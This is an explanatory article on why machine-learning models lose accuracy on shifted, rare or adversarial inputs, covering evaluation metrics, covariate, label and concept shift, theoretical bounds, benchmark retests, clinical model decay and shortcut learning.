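# How deployed machine-learning models lose accuracy on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, and how that is measured and disclosed

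## What an accuracy figure means and when it stops holding

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its developers usually publish an accuracy figure, the share of test cases it gets right, but other people then run the model on inputs that may be quite unlike the test cases. *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, an August 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that Workado had advertised 98% accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that caught only 53% of such text outside academic writing. A similar gap can occur in credit scoring, medical diagnosis and automated driving, and in language models that act as agents, doing tasks such as answering email or buying things for a user.

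### Training and test sets

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples, each pairing an input with a label, the correct answer for that input. For a loan model, the input might be an applicant's income and debts, and the label might be whether the applicant repaid. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs examples through the function, compares the outputs with the labels, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A model with enough parameters can nearly memorise its examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on other inputs.

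In the holdout method, developers set aside some of the data as a test set before training starts. They fit the model on the rest, the training set, and score it on the test set. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test cases. It estimates the model's expected accuracy over all the inputs that the same source could produce, which cannot be observed directly.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that together justify the step from the measured score to the expected one:

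- The test data are independent of the model, so nobody has trained on them.
- The test cases are independent draws from a single distribution, meaning one fixed pattern of how often each kind of input, and each correct answer, occurs.
- There are enough of them. With 1,000 cases and a score of 97%, the usual 95% margin of error is about one percentage point either way.

The first condition is easy to break. A team that trains fifty variants and keeps whichever scores best on the test set has used the test set to choose the model, and that model's score will tend to overstate its accuracy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), both textbooks, warn that such reuse invalidates the statistical guarantee. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and retiring each one after a round of use. Freiesleben and Zezulka are slightly less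 strict, pointing out that the inference remains valid after some reuse, though the margin of error can grow considerably and the test set then has to be larger.

### Accuracy and the other basic metrics

Accuracy counts every error equally, but the people affected seldom consider all errors equally serious. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of metric matters, using the real case of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test group was 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10% or more for "high risk", the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and cleared the other 296.

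| Metric | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the model classifies correctly | 710 of 894, or 0.79 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of true positives, here malignant tumours, that it flags | 414 of 434, or 0.95 |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives, here benign tumours, that it clears | 296 of 460, or 0.64 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that really are positive | 414 of 578, or 0.72 |
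| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.91 |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 23% more cancers than predicted |

So one model, tested on one group of patients, yields figures from 0.64 to 0.95, and a seller could quote any of them. (The 53% in the Workado complaint is a sensitivity; the best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%.) The modest 0.79 may not be a fault, because a 10% threshold produces false alarms by design. It means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated, on the view that missing a cancer is far worse.

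A model can also have a high AUC but poor calibration, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

Some of these metrics, including accuracy and precision, depend on how common the condition is. Sensitivity uses only the positive cases and specificity only the negative ones, so, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains, neither they nor the AUC change when only the ratio of positives to negatives changes. If a clinic used ADNEX where 10% of tumours were malignant instead of 49%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would drop from 0.79 to 0.67 and precision from 0.72 to 0.23. A rule that called every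 tumour benign would be more accurate, at 90%, but would find no cancers.

### The same-distribution assumption

A sound test measures a model's accuracy on the population that supplied the test data. Using the score to predict later accuracy assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this assumption as the contract behind supervised learning. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the assumption fails in healthcare and many other settings.

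The cost of failure is easy to place. Call the distribution behind the training and test data P, and the distribution in use Q. Then:

accuracy in use = test score + (accuracy on P − test score) + (accuracy on Q − accuracy on P)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. More test data from P makes the estimate of accuracy on P more precise, but it does not shrink or reveal the effect of the shift.

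Developers usually make this worse when they build a test set by shuffling one dataset and splitting it at random, so that both halves come from the same hospitals, cameras and years. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split can preserve the same artefact in both halves, so a model that relies on it does well on the test without the competence its score suggests.

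Medical researchers call a test on the population that supplied the training data internal validation, and a test on people from another place, period or setting external validation. The ADNEX figures above come from external validation. The model's developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, whereas the 894 women entered their study between 2015 and 2019. Internal validation could not have shown that the model would underestimate risk in this later group.

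External validation still covers only the populations that somebody chose to test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the population is therefore part of the accuracy claim, not a qualification to add afterwards. Automated driving already uses an operational design domain, a stated set of places, road types, weather and traffic conditions in which a system operates. Good results inside that domain don't support conclusions about driving outside it without more evidence. Similarly, a claim that a model is "97% accurate" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs on which accuracy was measured.

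Nguyen and colleagues stress that some distribution shifts degrade a model and others leave it working as well as before. If the new inputs are easier, accuracy goes up.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

The clinic example is a special case of a general rule. Sort the inputs into types. Overall accuracy, A, is then the accuracy on each type weighted by that type's share of the inputs:

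A = sum of (share of each input type × accuracy on it)

Take a model that gets 99% of common inputs right and 60% of rare ones. If the test set is 95% common and 5% rare, then

A = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 97.05%.

Now suppose that in use the rare inputs rise to 25% of the total:

A = 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 89.25%.

The model has not changed, and its accuracy on each type of input is the same as before. But its users now see almost 11 errors in every hundred answers, when the test led them to expect three. The 7.8-point fall in accuracy equals the share of traffic that moved, 20 points, multiplied by the 39-point gap between the two accuracies. If a model were equally accurate on both types, a change in the mix would not lower its overall accuracy.

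The overall figure also hides how poorly the model does on rare inputs in the original test. They produce about two thirds of the errors, but if the model got every rare input wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 94.05%. An ordinary test set also gives only an imprecise estimate of accuracy on rare inputs. Only about 50 of 1,000 test cases are rare, so the 60% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Someone who knew in advance that rare inputs would rise to 25% of the total could predict only that overall accuracy would be between about 86% and 93%.

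*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a measured example from CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Out-of-scope requests, which ask for something the assistant does not handle, made up 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation and 18.18% of the dataset's official test mixture. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, the precision of an unchanged policy for deciding which requests to answer fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to exactly match the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, but it did so by limiting coverage, the share of requests that the system answered itself, to 45.5%.

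These calculations change only the share of each input type. Accuracy within a type can also fall, for instance when the correct answer to the same input changes, and that loss is harder to correct by reweighting.

### Environment, chance and opponents

Difficult inputs reach a model by different routes, and the clearest way to tell them apart is to ask who or what selected them.

A changed environment produces out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender starts serving another country. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines OOD data more loosely as data from a different time than the training data, and possibly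 from different conditions or a different environment. The looser definition would include data that are merely newer, even if their distribution has not changed.

Edge cases arise by chance. They are rare inputs or combinations of conditions with few or no training examples. The driving literature calls them corner cases and has never fully agreed on a definition. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes them as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, so a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car could qualify however often it appears in the training data. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that such a scene is dangerous but known, and that the difficulty lies in how the car should behave. They define a corner case as an input and label whose joint probability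 in the training data is close to zero. Fog qualifies for a model trained only on clear-weather images, and so does an unfamiliar animal on the road.

Their definition usefully makes an edge case specific to a particular dataset. Fog, for example, is no longer an edge case once developers add foggy images to the training data. Schmidt and colleagues mention an earlier taxonomy that lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving under set conditions work only in traffic jams.

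Adversarial inputs come from an opponent. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Here, "adversarial input" also includes any unaltered input that an opponent searches for and finds the model already fails on.

Nearly the same unusual input can result from chance, a changed environment, or an opponent. Take a stop sign with half its face covered. In a city with mild winters, wet snow might stick to one sign on one morning by chance. If the operator then sends its cars to a mountain town where snow hides signs all winter, the environment has changed. An opponent could produce nearly the same image with white tape. The model's chance of misreading the sign may be similar each time, but the share of such inputs differs. Chance keeps it small and fairly steady, a new environment can raise it and keep it higher,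 and an opponent sets it directly. The opponent can also push accuracy on these inputs below the 60% in the example above, towards zero, by testing inputs first and sending only the ones that fail. The published score would remain 97.05%, because an average over naturally occurring inputs does not guarantee any minimum accuracy against an opponent.

### Software faults and model updates

Accuracy can also fall even when the people and events behind the inputs have not changed. Most deployed models receive features that other software computes from raw records, and that software can break. If a payroll feed switches from monthly to yearly income, a loan model will receive incomes twelve times too high. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how a system computes its features. The method represents each change as a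 transformation, applies the transformations to labelled reference data, and estimates both the model's current performance and how much of the lost performance a repair would recover. In controlled experiments, treating the two kinds of change separately and then combining them generally improved both estimates. The distinction affects what an operator should do, because retraining on the faulty income figures would build the fault into the new model.

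When a vendor updates a model, its accuracy on each type of input may rise or fall even when the mix of inputs stays the same.

A rough way to find the cause of a drop in accuracy is to rerun the original test cases through the live system, starting from the raw records so that the feature software is tested too. A lower score than before suggests a problem in that software or in the new version. If the score holds but accuracy on fresh cases has dropped, the more likely cause is a change in the inputs or a fault further upstream, such as a failing sensor, that stored records cannot reproduce. The check needs correct labels for the fresh cases, and Nguyen and colleagues note that these are often expensive to get after release, or unavailable because the predicted event has not happened yet.

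## How a change in the data lowers accuracy

A model's accuracy in use depends on how often each input turns up and on which answer is correct for it. Write x for an input and y for its label. The distribution is then p(x, y), the probability of meeting that input together with that label, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). In the first form, p(x) is the frequency of the input and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given that input. In the second, p(y) is the frequency of the label and p(x | y) describes what inputs with that label look like. Researchers name a distribution shift after the factor that changes.

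### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that predict suicide attempts from hospital records. Their example of covariate shift is the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the international list of diagnosis codes. After the switch, similar patients produce different inputs.

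Let a(x) be the chance that the model answers input x correctly. If p(y | x) has not changed, neither has a(x), so the whole effect comes from the new input frequencies, q(x):

accuracy in use = sum over all inputs of q(x) × a(x)

This is the same weighted average as before, except that each input is its own type. Accuracy therefore falls only if the traffic shifts towards inputs that the model already handled poorly.

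In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. It fits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Flu patients have much the same symptoms in January and July, but flu is more common in January. Moving ADNEX to a clinic where fewer tumours are malignant also causes a label shift.

Take a screening model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and suppose that the condition becomes ten times rarer. For every 10,000 people screened:

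| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Correctly cleared | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

Accuracy rises slightly because a larger share of people are now healthy, and the model is better at identifying healthy people than sick ones. But the share of alarms that are correct falls from two in three to less than one in six, which anyone monitoring only accuracy would miss.

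Label shift changes p(y | x) in a predictable way. In the first population, the odds that a person has the condition after an alarm are 2:1. When the odds before any test fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, the odds after an alarm fall by the same factor to 2:11, which is the 15% in the table. An operator who knows the new prevalence can apply the same correction to every probability the model produces, without retraining it.

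Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), which means the same input now calls for a different answer. Xiong and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the factors that drive suicide risk. A lending model faces concept shift when the economy worsens and applicants with the same income and debts start to default more often. Investors sued the US lending company Upstart over its claims about how well its model handled such a change. Under concept shift, a(x) itself falls, and reweighting the old test cases cannot reveal or correct for the loss because their labels are out of date.

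These shifts often occur together. Xiong and colleagues identified suicide attempts from diagnosis codes, so the move to ICD-10 changed how hospitals recorded both the labels and the inputs.

Which kind dominates depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the case that covariate shift is prevalent in images, since people label pictures consistently wherever they come from, and that changes in p(y | x) are prevalent in tables, since tables leave out variables that matter. Suppose a model predicts income from age, schooling and occupation. Local wage levels are not in the table, so the same row may go with a high income in one state and a modest one in another. With z for the missing variable:

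p(y | x) = sum over z of p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

If z is distributed differently in the new place, p(y | x) changes, even though income depends on x and z in the same way as before. Someone who can see only the table would call this concept shift. If the table included z, it would be covariate shift.

### A bound on the error after a shift

The best-known theoretical limit on the damage comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user, whose mail is different but who mostly agrees with the group about what spam is. For any model h in a class of models H that sort inputs into two categories:

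target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

(A further term covers the uncertainty in estimating d from a finite sample.)

- Source error is the error rate of h on the source distribution, which an ordinary test set estimates.
- The distance d compares the two sets of inputs. Pick any two models in H and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. Then d is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over every possible pair of models. It needs no labels.
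- λ is the error of the best joint model. Find the single model in H with the lowest combined error on source and target. λ is its source error plus its target error.

The proof uses the best joint model, h\*, whose errors on the source and the target add up to λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two models disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ.

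For example, if the source error is 3%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 17%. The distance term mostly reflects covariate shift. If the correct answers have changed between source and target, no single model can do well on both, and λ is large. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) labels the matching terms of a simpler version of the bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift" (another name for concept shift).

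In practice the bound is usually too loose to predict anything. The distance is a worst case over all pairs of models, and the pair that sets it may be unrelated to the model in use. A flexible class of models can often tell two hospitals' images apart by colour alone, which pushes ½ d towards 1, and the bound then permits an error rate of 100%. Ben-David and colleagues had already replaced a cruder distance, taken over all possible subsets of inputs, partly because it inflated the bound even more. The bound also depends on λ, which nobody can calculate without labels from the target. It is reasonable to assume that λ is small in the spam example, but not for a suicide-risk model going into a pandemic.

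### Why some shifts do no harm

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives a clear case in which new data lay far from the reference data but accuracy did not fall. Guan and Zhou had PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, classify small patches of tissue as tumour or normal. The patches came from five hospitals. Three used the same make of scanner, and their patches served as the reference. The fourth used a Hamamatsu scanner and the fifth a Philips. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of the last two hospitals and measured how far each batch lay from the reference data.

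Images from both hospitals differed greatly from the reference data. On two of the four measures, their batches were about 25 times further from the full reference set than batches of the reference data were. On a third, the Mahalanobis distance, the Hamamatsu batches were about 130 times further away and the Philips batches about 270 times. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 on the Hamamatsu images but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on the Philips images, even though the Philips images were further from the reference by Mahalanobis distance.

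The explanation is how the images moved relative to the classifier's decision boundary, which here is the predicted tumour probability of 0.5 that divides tumour from normal tissue. The predictions for the two groups both moved towards 0.5 and overlapped on the Hamamatsu images, but stayed well apart on the Philips images. A change in colour or contrast does no harm if it barely affects the model's score, and may help if it pushes the two groups further apart. It does harm if it moves inputs across the boundary, or so close to it that small differences decide the answer.

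Concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, can lower a model's accuracy even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. A large change in the inputs can also leave accuracy intact. Drift alarms that only compare inputs can therefore miss a loss of accuracy or go off when there is none.

Two hospitals are too few to show how often large shifts are harmless. Guan and Zhou also kept every batch at half tumour and half normal, a balance that a working laboratory would not have, which rules out label shift. AUC would not detect a shift that raised every predicted probability by the same amount and pushed healthy tissue over the 0.5 threshold.

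### The ImageNet retest and accuracy on the line

Experiments between 2019 and 2021 showed that the drop in accuracy from a shift in the data could be far more regular than the theory implied. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost ten years to rank image classifiers. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and hired workers on the same platform to check them using the same instructions.

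Every model did worse on the new pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for only about one point of each drop.

An obvious suspect was the years of tuning on the old test set. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most past results to learn from. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less:

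new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original set. An unintended difference in selection had therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

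If shifted accuracy follows standard accuracy this closely, a model can do better on shifted data simply by being better in general. Suppose one model goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted data, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

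effective robustness = shifted accuracy − the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. It measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard test set. Most techniques meant to make models robust had an effective robustness near zero on natural shifts, including many that worked on artificial ones such as added blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that was unreliable. One model trained on 11,000 categories of picture scored 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, while another trained on 300 million pictures scored 0.2 points below.

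A model can also score high on this measure and still be less accurate than one trained normally. Models trained to resist adversarial inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of near-identical video frames, meaning they lost less accuracy under the shift than expected. But for one common design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average, and the models were also less accurate before the shift.

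Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, then looked for the same straight line in other settings, with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. The pattern was:

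probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × probit(original accuracy) + b

with a and b fixed for each pair of datasets. For ImageNet and its retest, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between models. For satellite photographs taken in later years, it explained 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks, and changing the length of training or the amount of data only moved a model along its line.

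The researchers offer a simple theory of why this might happen. In it, two categories are two round clouds of points. The shift brings their centres closer together, to a fraction α of the original distance, and multiplies the spread of each cloud by γ. It also moves the centres in a random direction, which has little effect when there are many input variables. The slope a is then α/γ and b is close to zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that scored 80% before the shift would score about 72% after it, one at 95% would score about 88%, and one at 99% about 95%. The linear relationship depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the models, so it no longer holds if an opponent who knows the models chooses the direction.

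Such a line is much more informative than a distance bound, which only limits shifted accuracy to a band around the original. But Miller and colleagues also found cases where the line fit poorly. On Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images that Guan and Zhou later used, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. The fit was also poor on CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise added, where the line explained 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

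### Newer evidence on the trend

Later work has found conditions under which models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. Roughly, a model can fit a mislabelled example only by relying on some irrelevant detail of it. Relying on such details does little harm on familiar data, but it causes errors when a shift changes them.

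A second objection is that accuracy on the line may partly reflect which datasets researchers happened to collect. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, features that predict the answer only in the training data. Accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading test sets still show it, so by this argument they leave out the most harmful shifts.

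Averaging over all test cases can also produce a linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several hundred to several thousand models per task and recorded which shifted test cases each model got right. They then searched for a subset of cases on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

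A search for bad cases will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and checked it on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation close to zero, so the method was not just picking out hard or mislabelled images. The result varies a lot by task. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up half of the data for toxic online comments, but only 6% for a set of drawings and photographs.

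MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the university's own account of the research, reports that some of the models that performed best at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A hospital that chose a model by its average accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one for most of its patients.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) is a robotics benchmark built on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a can and putting it in a basket. It tested 17 robot-control models on eight tasks held back for evaluation, applying 22 static shifts before the robot started, such as a moved object or a different camera angle, and 20 runtime shifts while it was working. Static shifts cut success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points and runtime shifts by 16.7 to 32.5.

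The order changed too. Five models had success rates between 97.1% and 98.5% on the unaltered tasks, and a buyer would have had little reason to prefer one over another. Under static shifts they ranged from 55.9% to 71.2%:

| Model | Unaltered tasks | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
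| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |

FastWAM ranked second of the 17 on the unaltered tasks but tied for tenth under static shifts. Much of its decline came from changes to what the cameras showed, under which it succeeded 5.2% of the time.

The old trend is still present in these results. Across all 17 models, success on the unaltered tasks correlates with success under static shifts at about 0.89, though the figure drops to about 0.64 without two weak models. A standard test can still separate poor models from good ones, but it is much less useful for choosing among models that all score near the top of the scale.

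### Decline over time and between hospitals

Clinical models show how these shifts build up. Xiong and colleagues used the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, from 2005 to 2021. Their models predicted whether a patient would attempt suicide within a year of a randomly chosen visit. To measure ageing, they compared an old model with a new one on the same year's patients:

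loss from ageing = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 makes the loss a share of the model's advantage over guessing. A model trained on all the years available to it lost 5.1% of that advantage after two years and 12.1% after eight. If a new model had an AUC of 0.80, a 12.1% loss would put the eight-year-old model at about 0.76. Models trained on a single year of data lost more than 17% in eight years.

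The decline was uneven. On patients from 2020, the model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888, while the model trained on records up to 2015 had an AUC of 0.824. The coding system changed between those two cutoffs, which probably explains part of the gap, but the later model also had four more years of data.

The researchers' method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each year, considers the mixtures of these models that still work on recent patients, and chooses the model that does best in the worst case among them. It lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. ADAPT assumes that future data will resemble some mixture of past data, and the researchers accept that something like a new pandemic would need other measures. Another method, maximin, lost only 5.2% after eight years, mainly because it was less accurate to begin with, with an average AUC of 0.730 when new compared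 with 0.815 for ADAPT.

The effect of moving to another hospital is less clear. When Xiong and colleagues tested the Boston models on patients at Duke University's hospitals from the same year as the training data, average AUC was higher than in Boston for every method. On patients from 2020 alone, AUC averaged over models from different training years was lower at Duke, at 0.800 for ADAPT compared with 0.881 in Boston. Duke's records begin only in 2015, so the same-year averages may cover different years at the two places.

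When a model does worse at a new hospital, the hospital may have different patients or the model may be faulty. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes. They used Dutch records of patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter, and predicted who would die within 30 days. They trained a model on four of the five largest hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been the test hospital. They then repeated the test, weighting the outside patients so that their mix of ages, illnesses and other characteristics matched the training hospitals. This weighting holds p(x) fixed, so any remaining gap in performance must come from p(y | x) or from a model that fitted its training data too closely.

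In the unweighted test, the model did worse than expected at hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so most of it came from a different mix of patients. More of the gap remained at hospital 5, where the model itself is the more likely cause.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The score also depends on how common deaths are, which makes the hospitals a little harder to compare. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would score about 0.026 at hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, and 0.037 at hospital 4, where 3.9% did. The scores would therefore differ somewhat between hospitals even if the model were equally good at all of them. This makes the remaining gap at hospital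 5 more meaningful, since its death rate was the lowest of the five.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also scored each outside patient by how much they differed from the training patients. Errors rose with this difference at every hospital. At hospital 4, they rose gradually and then jumped for the tenth of patients who differed most. The four hospitals that supplied the model's training data could keep using it if they withheld its predictions for very unusual patients. Hospital 4 has many such patients, so it would need a version adapted to them.

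## Why models rely on features that fail elsewhere

Models often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. This happens because training reduces the model's average error on that data, and a shortcut can reduce it as much as any other predictive feature, or more.

### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a developer pools chest X-rays from two hospitals to train a pneumonia detector. Half the images show pneumonia. Hospital A treats pneumonia and Hospital B mostly does routine check-ups, so 90% of the pneumonia images come from A and 90% of the healthy ones from B. Technicians at A place a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The model can then use two features:

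- A cloudy patch in the lung, present in 80% of the pneumonia images and absent from 80% of the healthy ones. This feature is stable, because the disease causes it.
- Hospital A's marker, present in 90% of the pneumonia images and absent from 90% of the healthy ones. This is the shortcut, tied to the diagnosis only by how the developer collected the images.

Assume that the two features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Code each feature as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the label y as 1 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. A simple model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of pneumonia, p. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every image. Each training step then changes a feature's weight in proportion to

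average over all images of (y − p) × feature

At the first step, this average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the marker and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the patch, so the marker's weight grows faster. The formula does not depend on why a feature correlates with the label. Training settles when both averages reach zero, at a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the marker and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the patch. When the two features indicate different labels, the model always follows the marker because its weight is larger.

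Now suppose the hospitals swap roles after release. Only 10% of pneumonia images carry the marker, and 90% of healthy ones do. (This is a concept shift, since the same combination of patch and marker now calls for a different answer.)

| Model | Test set | Marker unrelated to diagnosis | Marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both features | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Patch only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

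A developer who chose between these models by test score would pick the wrong one.

The problem would have been visible in the model's worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy in any group of test images. If the images are sorted into four groups, by diagnosis and by whether the marker is present, the trained model gets every image right in the two large groups and every image wrong in the two small ones. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, compared with 80% for the patch-only model. However, calculating this score requires someone to think of sorting the images by marker.

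A model can rely on a shortcut because it is simple, even when it is the weaker predictor. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites theory and experiments in which neural networks favoured simple features and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better. A metal marker, for example, is much simpler to detect than a cloudy lung.

### Underspecification

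Sometimes a model can fit the training data equally well using a stable feature or a shortcut. If the patch and the marker in the example instead always appeared together in the training data, and both matched the diagnosis 90% of the time, only the sum of their weights would affect the output. Weights of 2.20 and 0, 0 and 2.20, or 1.10 and 1.10 would all produce the same predictions, and so the same training error and test score.

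Chance determines which of these models the developer gets. Developers usually start training from small random weights, and here every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If the patch's weight started slightly higher, the trained model follows the patch whenever the two features disagree. When the marker reverses and the patch stays reliable, that model is still 90% accurate, while a model whose marker weight started higher drops to 10%. A larger test set from the same source would not show which model the developer has, because both give identical answers on it.

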